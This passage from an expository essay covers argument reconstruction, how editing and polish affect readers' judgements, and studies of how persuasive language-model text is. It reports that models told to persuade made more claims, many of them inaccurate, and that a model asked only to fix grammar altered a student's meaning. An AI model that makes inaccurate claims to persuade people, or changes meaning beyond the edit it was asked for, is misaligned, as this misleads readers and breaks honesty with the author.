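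That is a large concession. Statements are consistent if they could all be true together, which is a much weaker condition than truth, and an honest writer can reason consistently from a false premise. Someone who sincerely believes that the number of jobs is fixed may write the same essay as the liar. Graham also thinks that the ideas in clumsy writing are usually wrong. An engineer who writes elegant Finnish but clumsy English is an exception, because her argument doesn't get worse when she translates it.

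### Winning and being reasonable

Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser brought style into pragma-dialectics in the late 1990s with the concept of strategic manoeuvring. People who argue want to win, but they also want to be reasonable, or at least to seem so, and they pursue both aims in every move. They choose which points to raise, adapt to what the audience already accepts, and pick their words. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser see nothing wrong with this. A manoeuvre becomes a fallacy, or "derails", only when the wish to win leads someone to break a rule of reasonable discussion.

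In one advertisement, the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds advised young people not to smoke. Its reasons were that smoking is an adult custom and is controversial, and it didn't mention lung cancer. The advice was good, but these were poor reasons to give teenagers, many of whom want to seem adult. Rewording the advertisement would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the choice of reasons.

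This account describes real arguers better than the idea that they reason first and add style later. It also explains how purple prose can be a bad choice of words without breaking any rule. But to judge whether a manoeuvre has derailed, a critic has to establish what the speaker claimed and what reasons she gave. Critics therefore still need to separate the reasons from the wording, even if arguers pursue the two aims together.

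### Reconstructing an ornate argument

Critics do this by argument reconstruction, which means restating a text as numbered premises and a conclusion so that readers can check the reasoning. This invented paragraph comes from a campaign to close a town's high street to cars:

> Once our high street sang with gossip and bargaining; now it groans beneath an endless iron herd. Fumes choke the air our children breathe, and parked metal squats where market stalls once bloomed. Yet across the river, Melbury banished the motor car from its high street, and within a year its tills were pealing like wedding bells. Shall we hug our chains while our neighbours dance? Let us cast out the car, and give this street back its beating heart.

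The conclusion is in the last sentence, but it is a proposal. Kock and Lantz (2023), in *Rhetorical Argumentation*, stress that practical arguments lead to proposals, and quote Aristotle's remark that "choice is not true or false". An argument can be valid in the logician's sense only if its conclusion is something that can be true, so the assessor has to turn the proposal into a statement: "The council should close the high street to cars." (Philosophers who doubt that such statements can be true can ask instead whether anyone who accepts the premises is committed to the proposal.)

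The assessor then lists the stated premises and replaces the loaded words.

| Words in the paragraph | Plain version |
|---|---|
| "Fumes choke the air our children breathe" | 1. Traffic fumes make the high street's air unhealthy for children. |
| "parked metal squats where market stalls once bloomed" | 2. Parked cars take up space where market stalls used to stand. |
| "Melbury banished the motor car … its tills were pealing like wedding bells" | 3. Nearby Melbury closed its high street to cars, and its shops' takings rose a good deal within a year. |
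| "Let us cast out the car" | Conclusion: The council should close the high street to cars. |

The check for colouring helps with word choice. "Fumes pollute the air" would be too weak a version of premise 1, because it could be true of a street with only a trace of exhaust. "Takings rose" would be too weak for premise 3, because few people would compare a 1% rise to wedding bells. Applying the check also takes some common sense. No street has a literally endless line of cars, and a critic who refuted the author on that point would be attacking a straw man.

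### Two ways to supply the missing premise

The argument isn't valid as it stands. All three premises could be true of a street that the council should keep open, for instance because people need to drive along it to reach the hospital. The author must be assuming a rule that connects her facts to the council's decision.

She may have a strict rule in mind: a council should close a high street to cars whenever it meets the three conditions in the premises. Let H(s) mean that traffic makes the air on street s unhealthy for children, P(s) that parked cars there take up former market space, M(s) that takings rose after a nearby town closed its own high street, and C(s) that the council should close s to cars. If h is the high street in question, the argument becomes:

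For every high street s: if H(s), P(s) and M(s), then C(s).
H(h), P(h) and M(h).
Therefore C(h).

This argument is valid, because the rule covers every high street, including h. But she may believe only that councils should close most high streets that meet the conditions. The argument is then invalid, because h could be an exception. It could still be cogent, like inferring from a reliable forecast that it will rain.

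The same weakness appears in a different place in each reconstruction. Suppose the high street is the main route to the hospital and closing it would dangerously delay patients.

| | Strict rule | Modest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied premise | Councils should close every high street that meets the three conditions. | Councils should close most high streets that meet the three conditions. |
| Is the argument valid? | Yes | No |
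| Effect of the hospital problem | It shows that the rule is false, so the argument is unsound. | The rule may still be true, but this street is probably an exception. |

One assessor may therefore report that the argument is valid but has a false premise, while another reports that it is invalid but that its premises may all be true. Both think the hospital defeats the case for closing the street, even though they seem to disagree.

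Charity means choosing the most reasonable interpretation the text allows. It favours the modest rule here, because few people believe that no exception could ever arise. A critic who supplied the strict rule only to refute it would be close to attacking a straw man. But the author expresses no doubt, and if she has written elsewhere that every town should do what Melbury did, the strict rule is the more accurate reading.

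A charitable assessor still shouldn't invent evidence. If he adds that a survey found little need for people to drive along the street, he is no longer assessing the campaigner's argument. He also shouldn't give her credit for validity that he has supplied himself. Any argument, even "The moon is round, so the council should close the high street", becomes valid if he adds the premise "If the other premises are true, so is the conclusion."

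### Testing the premises

Air-quality measurements would help settle premise 1. Even if that premise is true, the traffic may move to another road, perhaps one that passes a school. Old photographs and market licences could confirm premise 2, but they wouldn't show whether any stallholders want to come back.

Checking premise 3 requires the shops' accounts. Even if takings rose after the closure, the closure may not have caused the rise, as with the tablets and the cold. A better test would compare Melbury with similar towns that still allowed cars, in case takings rose everywhere that year. The assessor would also want to know whether Melbury had a new railway station or some other advantage that this town lacks.

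The supplied rule is different, because two people can agree on all these facts and still disagree about it. A shopkeeper whose customers drive in from the villages may give less weight to air quality than the parent of a child with asthma does. Kock and Lantz describe a study of 37 televised Danish debates in which a representative audience voted before and after. The researchers became convinced that both sides in such a debate may have good reasons, and that voters can legitimately weigh the same reason differently. They still thought some debaters argued badly, for example by giving irrelevant reasons or ignoring objections.

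This is a fair account of many political choices, but it doesn't make every weighting reasonable. A voter who gave no weight to children's health would need to explain why. And if closing the street would only move the fumes to the road outside the school, clean air is not a reason to close it, however much a voter values clean air.

### What the paraphrase lost

The reconstruction leaves out quite a lot of the paragraph.

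| Words in the paragraph | What the plain version lost | Whether it matters to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| "sang with gossip and bargaining" | The claim that the street used to be livelier | Perhaps, if closing it would bring the liveliness back |
| "beating heart" | The idea of the street as a place where people meet | Yes, if the author means it as a separate reason |
| "our children", "Let us" | A sense of common cause | No |
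| "hug our chains while our neighbours dance" | Mockery of anyone who wants to keep the cars | No, unless the author means that there are only two options |
| The rhythm and the images | Whatever pleasure or irritation they give | No |

Losing the "beating heart" metaphor may matter most, because many people would value a street where they could stop and talk even if the shops earned nothing extra. If the author means this, her argument has a fourth premise, and the list above makes her case look more commercial than it is. An assessor who dismisses every metaphor as decoration will miss such reasons.

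The question about chains could be a premise as well as an insult. The author may mean that the town must either close the street completely or leave it as it is, which overlooks closing it on market days only. But her argument doesn't need that premise, so a charitable assessor would leave it out and mention market-day closure separately.

The remaining losses don't matter to someone who wants to know whether the council should close the street. But someone trying to explain why the paragraph got a standing ovation at a public meeting might miss part of the reason if they read only the plain version.

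### Where the assessor's judgement comes in

Once two assessors agree on a numbered list and on what each line means, the argument's original wording has little further effect on their assessment. They should reach the same verdict on whether the conclusion follows, and if they don't, at least one of them has made a mistake. Melbury's accounts will also show the same figures whether the campaigner mentions wedding bells or "increased retail turnover".

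An assessor makes most of the judgements earlier, while writing the list. He has to decide how far to discount an exaggeration, which metaphors are reasons, and which premise to supply. In a practical argument, he also has to weigh the reasons. Two people can check these decisions by reconstructing the text separately and comparing their lists. If the lists differ, they can reread the text or ask the author what she meant. If the lists match but the verdicts differ, they can look for the premise or step they disagree on.

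Style can still affect a reconstruction by influencing the person who makes it. An assessor who finds the campaigner's prose ridiculous may supply the strict rule and ignore the "beating heart", while one who enjoys it may supply the modest rule and add a fourth premise. Giving the finished list to someone who has never seen the original won't correct this, because the first reader's reaction has already shaped the list. Comparing a list made by a reader who likes ornate prose with one made by a reader who can't stand it would at least show where that reaction had made a difference.

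## What editors change, and what polish tells a reader

Readers who judge an author by her prose may be judging the work of her editor or a language model. The campaigner who wanted cars off the high street chose every word of her paragraph, but if she had sent it to a newspaper, an editor might have cut the references to the iron herd and the wedding bells before publishing it.

### Five kinds of editing

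A structural editor decides what a text should cover and in what order. A line editor rewrites sentences to make them clearer or better suited to the audience, while a copy-editor corrects spelling, grammar and inconsistencies. A fact-checker compares statements with their sources. Peer reviewers are specialists who advise a journal's editor on whether to publish a paper and how to improve it. Publishers use these names loosely, and one person often does several of these jobs.

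Each of them would look for different faults in an article by the campaigner.

| Kind of editing | A fault it could catch | A fault it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Structural editing | The article never answers shopkeepers who fear losing customers. | Melbury's takings didn't really rise. |
| Line editing | The imagery is overdone, and "cast out the car" may or may not include delivery vans. | Melbury differs from this town in some important way. |
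| Copy-editing | The takings rise "within a year" on one page and "in eighteen months" on another. | A false figure appears consistently throughout. |
| Fact-checking | Takings rose by only 1%, or an opponent never said what the author claims he said. | Something other than the closure caused the rise. |
| Peer review | Takings may have risen in every town that year. | Somebody invented the figures. |

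Of the five, only peer review has a central purpose of testing the reasoning. *Editorial peer review for improving the quality of reports of biomedical studies* (2007) describes it as "critique, effort to disprove". A good structural editor also does some of this, for example by asking how a section supports the conclusion. A fact-checker tests premises one at a time, which can show that an argument is unsound without checking whether its conclusion follows. Fact-checking is also the best protection against straw men if the checker verifies what opponents said, as well as names and dates.

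Line editors and copy-editors sometimes find a gap in the reasoning by accident, when they try to clarify a sentence and find it has no clear meaning. Mostly, though, they change the features of style that readers use to judge whether an argument is sound.

Fletcher and Fletcher (2011), in *The effectiveness of journal peer review*, warn that peer reviewers are too far from the data to notice if someone collected it carelessly or made it up. Reviewers of the same manuscript also tend to disagree. The Fletchers don't see this as a fault, because an editor may deliberately choose reviewers who will notice different things, such as an expert on heart failure and an expert on trial design.

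### What medical journals improve

In 1994 Steven Goodman and colleagues compared manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine* with the versions it published. According to the Fletchers, who were among Goodman's co-authors, 33 of 34 measures of quality improved. The biggest gains were in the discussion of each study's limitations, the generalisations, the tone of the conclusions, and the use of confidence intervals, which show how uncertain an estimate is. The weakest manuscripts improved most.

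These measures concerned how the research was reported, so a badly designed trial remained badly designed. But the changes could improve an argument. A small trial may be good evidence that a drug helped the patients who took part but poor evidence that it works for everyone. An author who limits her conclusion to those patients makes her argument more cogent without collecting more data.

Every manuscript went through peer review, editing and revision by its authors, so Goodman's comparison can't show which of these helped. Other studies suggest that reviewers make authors more candid. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* compares 446 reports of randomised trials before and after review. The average number of sentences acknowledging a limitation rose from 2.48 to 3.87. Of the 202 manuscripts that originally mentioned no limitations, 63 mentioned at least one when published,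 but the other 139 still mentioned none.

A reviewer who checks a specific part of the reasoning also seems to help. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines two experiments at a Spanish medical journal, *Medicina Clínica*, in which some manuscripts went to an additional reviewer who checked the statistics. The final versions of these manuscripts scored 0.58 standard deviations higher for quality than manuscripts that had the usual review. The gain is substantial, but the experiments covered only 105 manuscripts, and the same team ran both.

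The main evidence on the later stages of editing comes from *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals*, a review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. The review defines technical editing as proofreading, correcting grammar, applying a journal's house style and checking references. It found 32 studies, few of them rigorous. In two studies, articles became more readable between acceptance and publication, and in another two they reported the research better. These results don't show which part of the editing helped.

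Cochrane also looked at 66 surveys of references in medical articles. In the median survey, 38% of citations contained an error and 20% of quotations were inaccurate. A wrong page number rarely matters to an argument, but an inaccurate quotation may misrepresent an opponent's position. A professionally edited article can therefore still contain a straw man.

Gains from peer review and editing may also be fairly small at journals that attract good manuscripts. HealthDay's *Peer review editorial process yield improvements in RCT abstracts* (2025) describes a study of 496 trial reports submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, most of which other journals eventually published. The abstracts improved in an average of 0.9 areas among those the researchers assessed.

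### Thirty papers, edited and unedited

Measuring how polish alone affects a specialist's verdict requires two versions of the same paper. For *Writing Matters* (2023), Feld, Lines and Ross collected 30 papers by 22 doctoral students in economics at New Zealand universities, offering free editing in return. Only four of the students were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper, one working on its structure and the other on its sentences. They concentrated on the title, abstract and introduction.

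The researchers then recruited 30 economists with doctorates, including four journal editors. Each judged ten papers, five original and five edited, and nobody saw both versions of any paper. The economists didn't know that anyone had edited the papers, and only six guessed that the study was about writing. A separate group of 18 writing experts judged the prose in the same way.

The writing experts rated the writing in the edited papers 1.22 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.60 standard deviations. They also found the edited papers more concise and easier to read, with fewer mistakes and clearer key messages. Editing changed the economists' judgements less.

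| What the economists judged | Original papers | Change with editing |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of the paper, in standard deviations | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Chance that they would accept it for a conference | 58.8% | +8.4 percentage points |
| Chance that a good journal would publish it | 33.1% | +4.1 percentage points |
| Chance that they would reject it at once as a journal's editor | 47.7% | −5.1 percentage points (not significant) |
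| Quality of the writing, in standard deviations | −0.16 | +0.20 (not significant) |

An increase of 8.4 percentage points is a good result for six hours' work. The economists' opinion of the papers rose about as much as their opinion of the writing, so they apparently gave the research some credit for the editing. That may have been reasonable, since they were asked about the quality of the paper, and explaining the findings clearly makes a paper better even if the findings are the same.

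The economists spent a median of only 4.5 minutes on each paper. Their instructions suggested reading the abstract and introduction and skimming the rest, so they paid most attention to the parts the editors had changed most. Conference committees often work like this. A reviewer who spends a day checking a paper's calculations may care less about how it reads. The economists also estimated how likely they were to accept each paper without having to reject others to make room for it, whereas a real committee has a limited number of places.

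Editing seemed to help badly written papers most. The writing experts rated the worse-written half 1.04 standard deviations better after editing, compared with 0.17 for the better-written half. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because Feld and colleagues sorted the papers by three experts' ratings of each original, then used the same ratings to measure the improvement. A paper that got three harsh ratings by chance would appear to improve even if editing did nothing. The economists' ratings avoid this problem. Their stated chance of accepting a paper rose by 11.1 points for the worse-written half and 5.8 for the better-written half, but the difference between those gains could easily be due to chance.

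Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells editing, and they edited some of the papers themselves. But the team registered its plan in advance, and its main results are more convincing than the opposite result Armstrong got from rewriting four short passages.

### Whether the edits changed the claims

Feld and colleagues can credit the higher ratings to the writing only if the editors didn't change the research, so they instructed the editors to leave the content as it was. The students checked that each edited version kept its original meaning, and Feld, the only economist of the three, confirmed that the students hadn't changed the content either. The researchers add that the editors didn't know enough economics to alter anything technical.

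An editor who doesn't know a subject can't always tell which words matter. The editors' guideline included the heading "Remove hedging", with "all else equal", "fairly" and "I would argue" as examples of phrases that writers don't always need. Removing "I would argue" usually changes nothing. But "All else equal, higher rents reduce the number of tenants" can be true in a growing city where the number of tenants rises every year. Without "all else equal", readers may expect the number to fall. The guideline did warn that some statements need qualifying, and the students could object to a cut. But a student who wants to publish has little reason to object to a stronger claim, and one who is writing in a second language may not notice the difference.

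The editors could also change what a hurried reader learned. Their guideline called for an abstract that gave the research question, method and main findings, and an introduction with a paragraph on the paper's contribution. Moving a student's main finding from page 20 to page 1 would add no content, but most of the economists would see a finding they would otherwise have missed. Some of the gain in ratings probably came from this kind of help rather than from smoother sentences.

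I doubt that stronger claims explain much of the gain, given the students' checks. But the guideline's approach to hedging is very different from what happened at the *Annals*, where the tone of the conclusions was among the things that improved most and authors discussed their limitations more fully. A confident sentence in a published paper may reflect strong evidence, or an editor may have cut the word "probably" to shorten it.

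Language models make such changes more freely. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021 and revised after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to three commercial models and asked for several kinds of revision, from a thorough rewrite to a grammar correction.

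One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed "perhaps", but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The new sentence reads smoothly, but its reason now supports the opposite conclusion.

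The researchers compared whole essays by converting each one into numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The models' revisions moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction, even when the researchers asked for minimal changes. These numbers also reflect vocabulary and tone, so some of the movement is probably a change of style, but the example shows that the meaning changed too. An author who uses a model to correct her grammar should compare the two versions claim by claim, as the students in New Zealand did with their editors' work.

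### Why polish used to mean something

A reader who takes polish as a sign of care is relying on what economists call a signal. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a qualification could reveal a worker's ability even if studying for it taught nothing useful. The qualification must take able workers less effort or money to get than it takes others. Able workers then find it worth getting and others don't, so an employer can tell them apart. If it takes everyone the same effort and money, even a lot of both, and everyone has the same to gain, the employer can't use it to tell them apart.

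Applied to prose, this means polish shows care only while it takes careless authors more work than careful ones. That is plausible when authors revise their own work, since someone who has already thought an argument through has less to sort out. Suppose a reputation for care is worth ten hours' work to any author, and polishing takes the following amounts of work.

| How an author gets polished prose (invented figures) | Cost to a careful author | Cost to a careless author | Who finds it worthwhile |
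|---|---|---|---|
| Revising it alone | 4 hours' work | 15 hours' work | Careful authors |
| Paying an editor | 5 hours' pay | 5 hours' pay | Both |
| Using a language model | A few minutes | A few minutes | Both |

If only careful authors polish their work, polished prose is proof of a careful author. If all authors do, polish is equally common among careful and careless authors, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and a reader can't use polish to distinguish them.

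Hired editors had therefore made polish a weaker sign of care long before language models existed. An author who can afford an editor can submit polished prose without having been careful, and a careful author may still make language errors when writing in her second language. Editors could fix many of the faults in the New Zealand students' originals in six hours, and those faults were poor evidence about the quality of the economics. But editors cost money, so many authors still did without them, and polish remained some evidence of care.

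Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tracked a similar signal on Freelancer.com, a website where programmers apply for short jobs. They scored how closely each written application matched the job advertised. Before language models were widely used, applicants who spent longer on an application tended to write better-matched ones, and those applicants were more likely to finish the job successfully. Employers valued a score one standard deviation higher as much as an asking price $26 lower, when asking prices ranged from $30 to $250.

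After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for well-matched applications, and such applications no longer predicted whether the programmer would finish the job. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, the better-matched ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by simulating the earlier market as if written applications gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of programmers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. A well-matched application also takes more than polish, because it has to address the particular job. The study shows how quickly readers can lose a cue once it becomes easy to produce, but it doesn't measure what they lose when they judge arguments.

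*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) makes the corresponding argument about research papers, calling the problem "polished mediocrity". AI programs that carry out research tasks produce fluent text, tidy figures and properly formatted references even when the results are thin. Rough drafts used to give reviewers some idea of how much work an author had done, and that information disappears when every manuscript looks professional. The paper offers no data for this argument, but there is some evidence for it.

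### Difficult prose before and after language models

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect help from a language model, they had a model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, noted how the words changed, and looked for the same pattern in later abstracts. They measured the difficulty of the prose with a standard formula based on sentence and word length.

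For preprints since 2023, they then checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Harder prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no detected help from a model, but with a lower chance among papers with detected help. The researchers found the same reversal for promotional language, and also when they used reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2024, which avoids the problem of waiting for publication.

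The reversal doesn't show that language models made the papers worse. Authors chose whether to use a model, and those who did may have differed in other ways. Detection from abstracts also misses authors who thoroughly rewrite a model's text. The most complicated prose in the detected group may therefore come from authors who left the model's wording alone, and an author who doesn't revise her abstract may not have checked her results either. Difficult prose would then be a sign of carelessness that the model didn't cause.

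Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, particularly for papers posted in the spring of 2024, which had only a few weeks to be published. The models available by June 2024 were much weaker than current ones, so the pattern may have changed.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex language from a model often "disguises weak scientific contributions". Their results don't quite support this, because reviewers gave those papers lower scores. The results do support the more modest conclusion that readers can't use difficult prose as a cue to a paper's quality without knowing whether a model helped to write it. Among the papers in this study, complex language was a good sign when a model hadn't helped and a bad sign when it had.

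Losing the cue matters more because there are more papers to judge. Authors who started using language models then posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the repository, than similar authors who didn't. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that overworked editors will rely more on authors' reputations and universities. Those cues are harder to fake than good prose, but relying on them would disadvantage unknown researchers just as language models are helping many of them write fluent English.

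The preference for difficult prose in papers without detected help is compatible with the findings of Feld and colleagues, whose economists preferred papers that editors had made easier to read. Kusumegi's team compared different papers, while Feld's compared versions of the same paper. Suppose a thorough paper requires 16 years of schooling to read and a thin one 14. An editor could lower both figures by 0.6, about the average change in the introductions edited for Feld's study, and both papers might get better ratings. The thorough paper would still be harder to read and more likely to be published. An author who made her own paper harder to read in order to look thorough would be misreading the comparison.

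### What professional writers remove from a model's prose

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu asked 18 writers trained in creative writing to improve 1,057 paragraphs written by three language models. Most of the paragraphs were fiction, and the rest were non-fiction, including travel and food writing. The writers made 8,035 edits and labelled each by the kind of fault it corrected.

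One category was purple prose, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as using abstract words, adjectives and metaphors "to convey little information". In one paragraph, a mother's sobs left behind "a residue of weary resilience". The writer who edited the paragraph replaced most of it with short sentences such as "She cried without relief." The models had produced this prose even though the researchers had told them to avoid ornamental language.

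Awkward wording was the most common fault, accounting for 28% of the edits, followed by poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and clichés (17%). Purple prose, inconsistent tenses and lack of detail together made up the rest.

The writers didn't always agree about which prose was purple. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one of which contained the phrase "an unsettling sense of mystery that gnawed at me". One writer called this purple prose and deleted it, another called it a cliché and rewrote it, and the third left it alone. If professionals differ this much over a single phrase, an ordinary reader who calls an essay purple is partly expressing her own taste.

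After editing each paragraph, the writers also rated the model's original version from 1 to 10. Higher-rated paragraphs had needed fewer corrections for clichés and awkward wording, but about as many for lack of detail. So a trained writer could rate a vague paragraph highly. Most of the paragraphs were scenes from stories, where detail helps a reader picture what happens, and the models date from 2024. But the same could easily be true of an argument, where the missing detail may be the evidence.

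A program that compares the wording of two passages classified about 70% of the edits that weren't deletions as keeping the original meaning, though the researchers admit that their cutoff was fairly arbitrary. Many of the changes still clearly went beyond style. One writer replaced a vague phrase about "unsaid words" with the fact that a character hadn't told her family her boyfriend was black. Editing vague prose well often means adding something the draft lacked, and in an argument only someone who knows the facts can do that.

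Language models have also changed the vocabulary of published research. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* (2025) reports a study of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. After the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, verbs such as "delves", "underscores" and "showcasing" became much more common. Earlier surges had mainly involved words for new subjects, such as "remdesivir", a Covid drug. The researchers estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

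A sudden rise in the use of "delves" is good evidence that many authors were using language models, but it doesn't show that any particular author was, because some people have always used the word. It is even weaker evidence about whether an argument is sound, since a researcher might use a model to polish a careful summary of a good experiment or to write up a bad one. Authors can also easily remove the word. One reader commented under the article that they liked "delve" but didn't dare use it any more.

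## Why text by language models persuades

A paragraph that a professional writer would correct heavily can still change a reader's mind. A language model's text might persuade because its reasons are good, because it gives so many of them, or because it reads smoothly and sounds well informed. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to change one and keep the others the same, which few experiments have managed.

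### Sounding persuasive and winning debates

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested whether the debaters that readers find persuasive are also the ones that win. They staged 192 written debates about how far the British government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three language models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium), with each model in three configurations. In the basic configuration, the model wrote replies on its own. In the second, some copies of the model proposed sentences and another chose the most persuasive. The third added a database of political arguments. Of the debates, 144 were between models, 36 were between a model and a student, and 12 were between students.

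The rules came from a formal theory of dialogue by Henry Prakken. Debaters could make a claim, question one, ask for a reason, give a reason, concede a point or retract a claim. A debater who conceded the opponent's opening claim or retracted their own lost. If nobody had lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes in debates with a student, the debate was a draw.

The researchers then showed British crowdworkers pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and asked which speaker was more persuasive. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, giving 9,702 judgements. To rank the debaters, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater a strength that best fits the results:

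P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B, so debaters of equal strength each have a 50% chance. The researchers made one ranking from the readers' choices and another from the debate results.

The nine model configurations took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness. The student who ranked first by debate results was 15th for perceived persuasiveness. Robinson and colleagues write that six students were in the top ten by debate results, but their table shows five. For all three models, the configuration with copies and a database ranked above the basic one for perceived persuasiveness but below it by debate results.

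| Place among 22 debaters | Readers' choices: basic | Readers' choices: copies and database | Debate results: basic | Debate results: copies and database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Robinson and colleagues compared the two rankings using the normalised Kendall distance, the share of all pairs of debaters that the rankings put in opposite orders. The distance was 0.381, or 88 of the 231 pairs. Two unrelated rankings would disagree about 115 pairs on average, so these two agreed slightly more than expected by chance.

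The two rankings in the table agree as much as they do because models tended to beat students on both measures. The rankings disagree on the order of only 27 of the 117 pairs made up of a student and a model. But they disagree on 39 of the 78 pairs of students, exactly as many as expected by chance, and on 22 of the 36 pairs of models. So among students or among models, readers' preferences gave no useful indication of who did better in the debates.

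Robinson and colleagues see a gap between fluency and "formal argumentative strength". But the debate results are a poor measure of soundness, because a debater can lose with a sound case by conceding too readily or avoid losing with a terrible one by never conceding. The rules didn't require anyone to check whether the premises were true. Each model also judged whether its own replies amounted to defeat, so differences in how readily models admit defeat could have affected the ranking.

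The experiment also produced little data. The students had fewer than five debates each on average, and many pairs of debaters never faced each other. With so few results, the rankings could differ considerably even if both measured the same quality, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The students were also fairly weak opponents, since some didn't know the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions. The experiment is decent evidence that readers preferred the models' text to the students', but it can't show whether they preferred the reasons or the presentation.

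### More claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, varied the models' instructions to find out what persuades people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement about it from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers measured persuasion by how much more people agreed at the end than a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

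When the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as possible, it shifted agreement by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 when they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. No other strategy did as well, and some, including appeals to the person's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than a point.

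Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between the conditions they tested. The claims may not be the cause, since a model told to use evidence may also choose more relevant reasons. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight strategies averaged 0.76, but its margin of error ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

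Most of this evidence comes from conversations, in which a model can respond to what the person has just written. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same models, which implies that the message alone shifted agreement by about 7 points.

When the models made more claims, a smaller share of them were accurate. A model with web search rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift agreement by 15.9 points. That combination made 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average condition made fewer than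 six, 16% of them inaccurate.

False claims might persuade better because an author who invents evidence can invent exactly what the argument needs. The researchers tested this by telling one model to use fabricated information. The model became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. More usefully, across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect on persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason the text persuades.

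### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders than Robinson's students. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants again rated their agreement with political statements before and after a written conversation.

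| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models also raised more money than canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a model increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity.

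The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation.

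This is the best evidence that quantity matters, because the same models became much less persuasive when they could write less. But the restriction changed the length, the speed and the number of claims together. A longer reply also leaves room to explain a reason properly or answer another objection.

Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Confident wording doesn't seem to explain why the models were more persuasive than the humans. The models used fewer emphatic words, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences didn't reduce their lead.

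The number of claims alone doesn't explain how persuasive the coached debaters were. Coaching raised their average by 1.6 claims, or 54%, to between four and five per conversation. Their persuasiveness showed no statistically significant increase, yet it matched that of the restricted models, which made about 12 claims. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or perhaps the first few claims account for most of the persuasion.

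When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on agreement had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

### Why a list of facts convinces

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons more claims might persuade more people. Each claim may add some support, a longer list is more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular reader, or readers may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. It isn't possible to tell from the experiments which of these explanations is correct.

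This invented paragraph shows how the cue might work:

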